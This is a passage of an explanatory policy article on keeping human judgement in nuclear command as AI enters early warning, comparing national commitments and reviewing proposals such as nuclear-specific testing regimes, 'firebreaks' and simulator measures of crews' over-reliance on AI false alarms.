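| Section 1638, United States | Only carrying out the president's decision | No; it welcomes AI in early warning | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| French and British policy | Yes | Probably, through the word "informing" | No |
| Political Declaration, revised version of 2023 | No nuclear clause | Indirectly, through training against automation bias | No |
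| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes, as part of nuclear command | No, though it urges states to publish policies |

In the earlier example of wildfires near a Russian missile field, the plain display could meet every requirement in the table. Officers were at their consoles, they reported high confidence because the screen showed 97%, and the president kept the final decision.

### Why the requirements stay general

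The American military has not published a detailed case for keeping its requirements general, but officials' remarks suggest some reasons, including a wish to avoid ruling out technologies. General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM, said in 2024 that the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise nuclear command, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He also said that research had to map the unintended effects AI could have on nuclear decisions. A detailed rule written before that research was finished might regulate the wrong thing.

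Lack of knowledge is another obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington that February. Participants said policymakers often knew too little about current AI models to write precise rules, and developers knew too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in a crisis.

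If the United States announced that its crews must spend at least two minutes on each alarm, an enemy would know how long they were likely to take. A fixed minimum could also do harm in a real attack from a nearby submarine, when the president might have only a few minutes in all.

These reasons support keeping a minimum time secret more than they support having none. Congress could order STRATCOM to set a minimum and to report in secret to the congressional armed services committees on how often crews get that much time. Congress could also require a test result rather than a particular design, so engineers could still change the software. The minimum hit rates for European airport screeners show that such rules are workable.

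Some officials may also think the danger is small. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability at the Joint Staff, wrote an essay for the Washington meeting, and the Federation of American Scientists published the essay with its report. He considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk in the existing system, which is already largely automated. He gives no figures. The claim is plausible if it refers to the number of false alarms, but it doesn't cover whether people would be more likely to believe them.

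Long suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness to the assessment of an attack. In the earlier example with one false alarm a decade, a crisis raised the chance that an alarm was real from 9% to 60%. If the software had already accounted for the crisis and the officer accounted for it again, the officer would put the chance at about 96% rather than 60%. Requiring the software to show the sensor evidence separately from the intelligence would prevent this mistake without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

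### Proposals to fill the gap

The most specific proposal about operators is in a Federation of American Scientists memo by one of its policy fellows. The memo recommends a standard framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear systems. STRATCOM, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the agency that maintains American warheads, and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework together, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it.

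Under this framework, testers would measure how often a system makes confident errors in realistic conditions. They would also watch operators use it when they are "tired, distracted, or under pressure", and attack the system to see how the software and its users respond. This would go well beyond the existing commitments because it would measure the officer's mistakes.

The memo takes its list of dangers mainly from generative AI, such as chatbots that invent facts, but a track classifier is more likely to err by giving a high score to a kind of object that was not in its training data. The memo also sets no pass mark. STRATCOM would help to judge systems that it wants to use, so a test would be more convincing if somebody outside the command ran it or at least saw the results. Independent fail-safe reviews could do that, but they have been rare.

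The Federation's March 2026 report lists options for discussion, which the participants did not necessarily endorse. One is a testing regime specific to nuclear uses, covering false alarms, manipulation, changes in a model's performance over time, and how well people and software perform together. Another is to avoid systems that automatically shorten deliberation. One panellist argued that slowness is valuable in a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI.

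The report also proposes "firebreaks", which would stop a tool approved for a minor task from taking on a more sensitive one without a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation. A false-track filter could easily take on a more sensitive task. The Space Force might approve it to remove routine clutter, and later display its score beside an attack alarm because the score was already available. The threat-detection software that DIU requested in September 2026 is meant to run either with an analyst in charge or with no human at all. Without a firebreak, switching between the two could take only a change of settings.

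In another essay in the report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the American programme for vetting people who work with nuclear weapons will have to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command. Adding a test of judgement to the programme would be practical, because it already determines who may do this work. Higgins recommends that decision-makers always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources, and that governments use AI to give people more time rather than to speed up their decisions.

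None of these proposals defines independence from the machine, but examiners could measure it in a simulator. They would compare how often crews accept a false alarm when the software wrongly confirms it and when they see only the sensor data. In Tao's experiment, the equivalent gap was about 23 percentage points for people whose AI adviser had a perfect record. A government might require a gap of less than five points.

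If crews accepted about 10% of false alarms unaided, examiners would need roughly 280 trials with the software and 280 without it to measure the difference in acceptance rates to within five percentage points. Thirty crews doing one trial a week could finish in about 19 weeks. Examiners would have to mix these trials with simulated attacks, because a crew that dismissed every alarm would show no difference between the two conditions.
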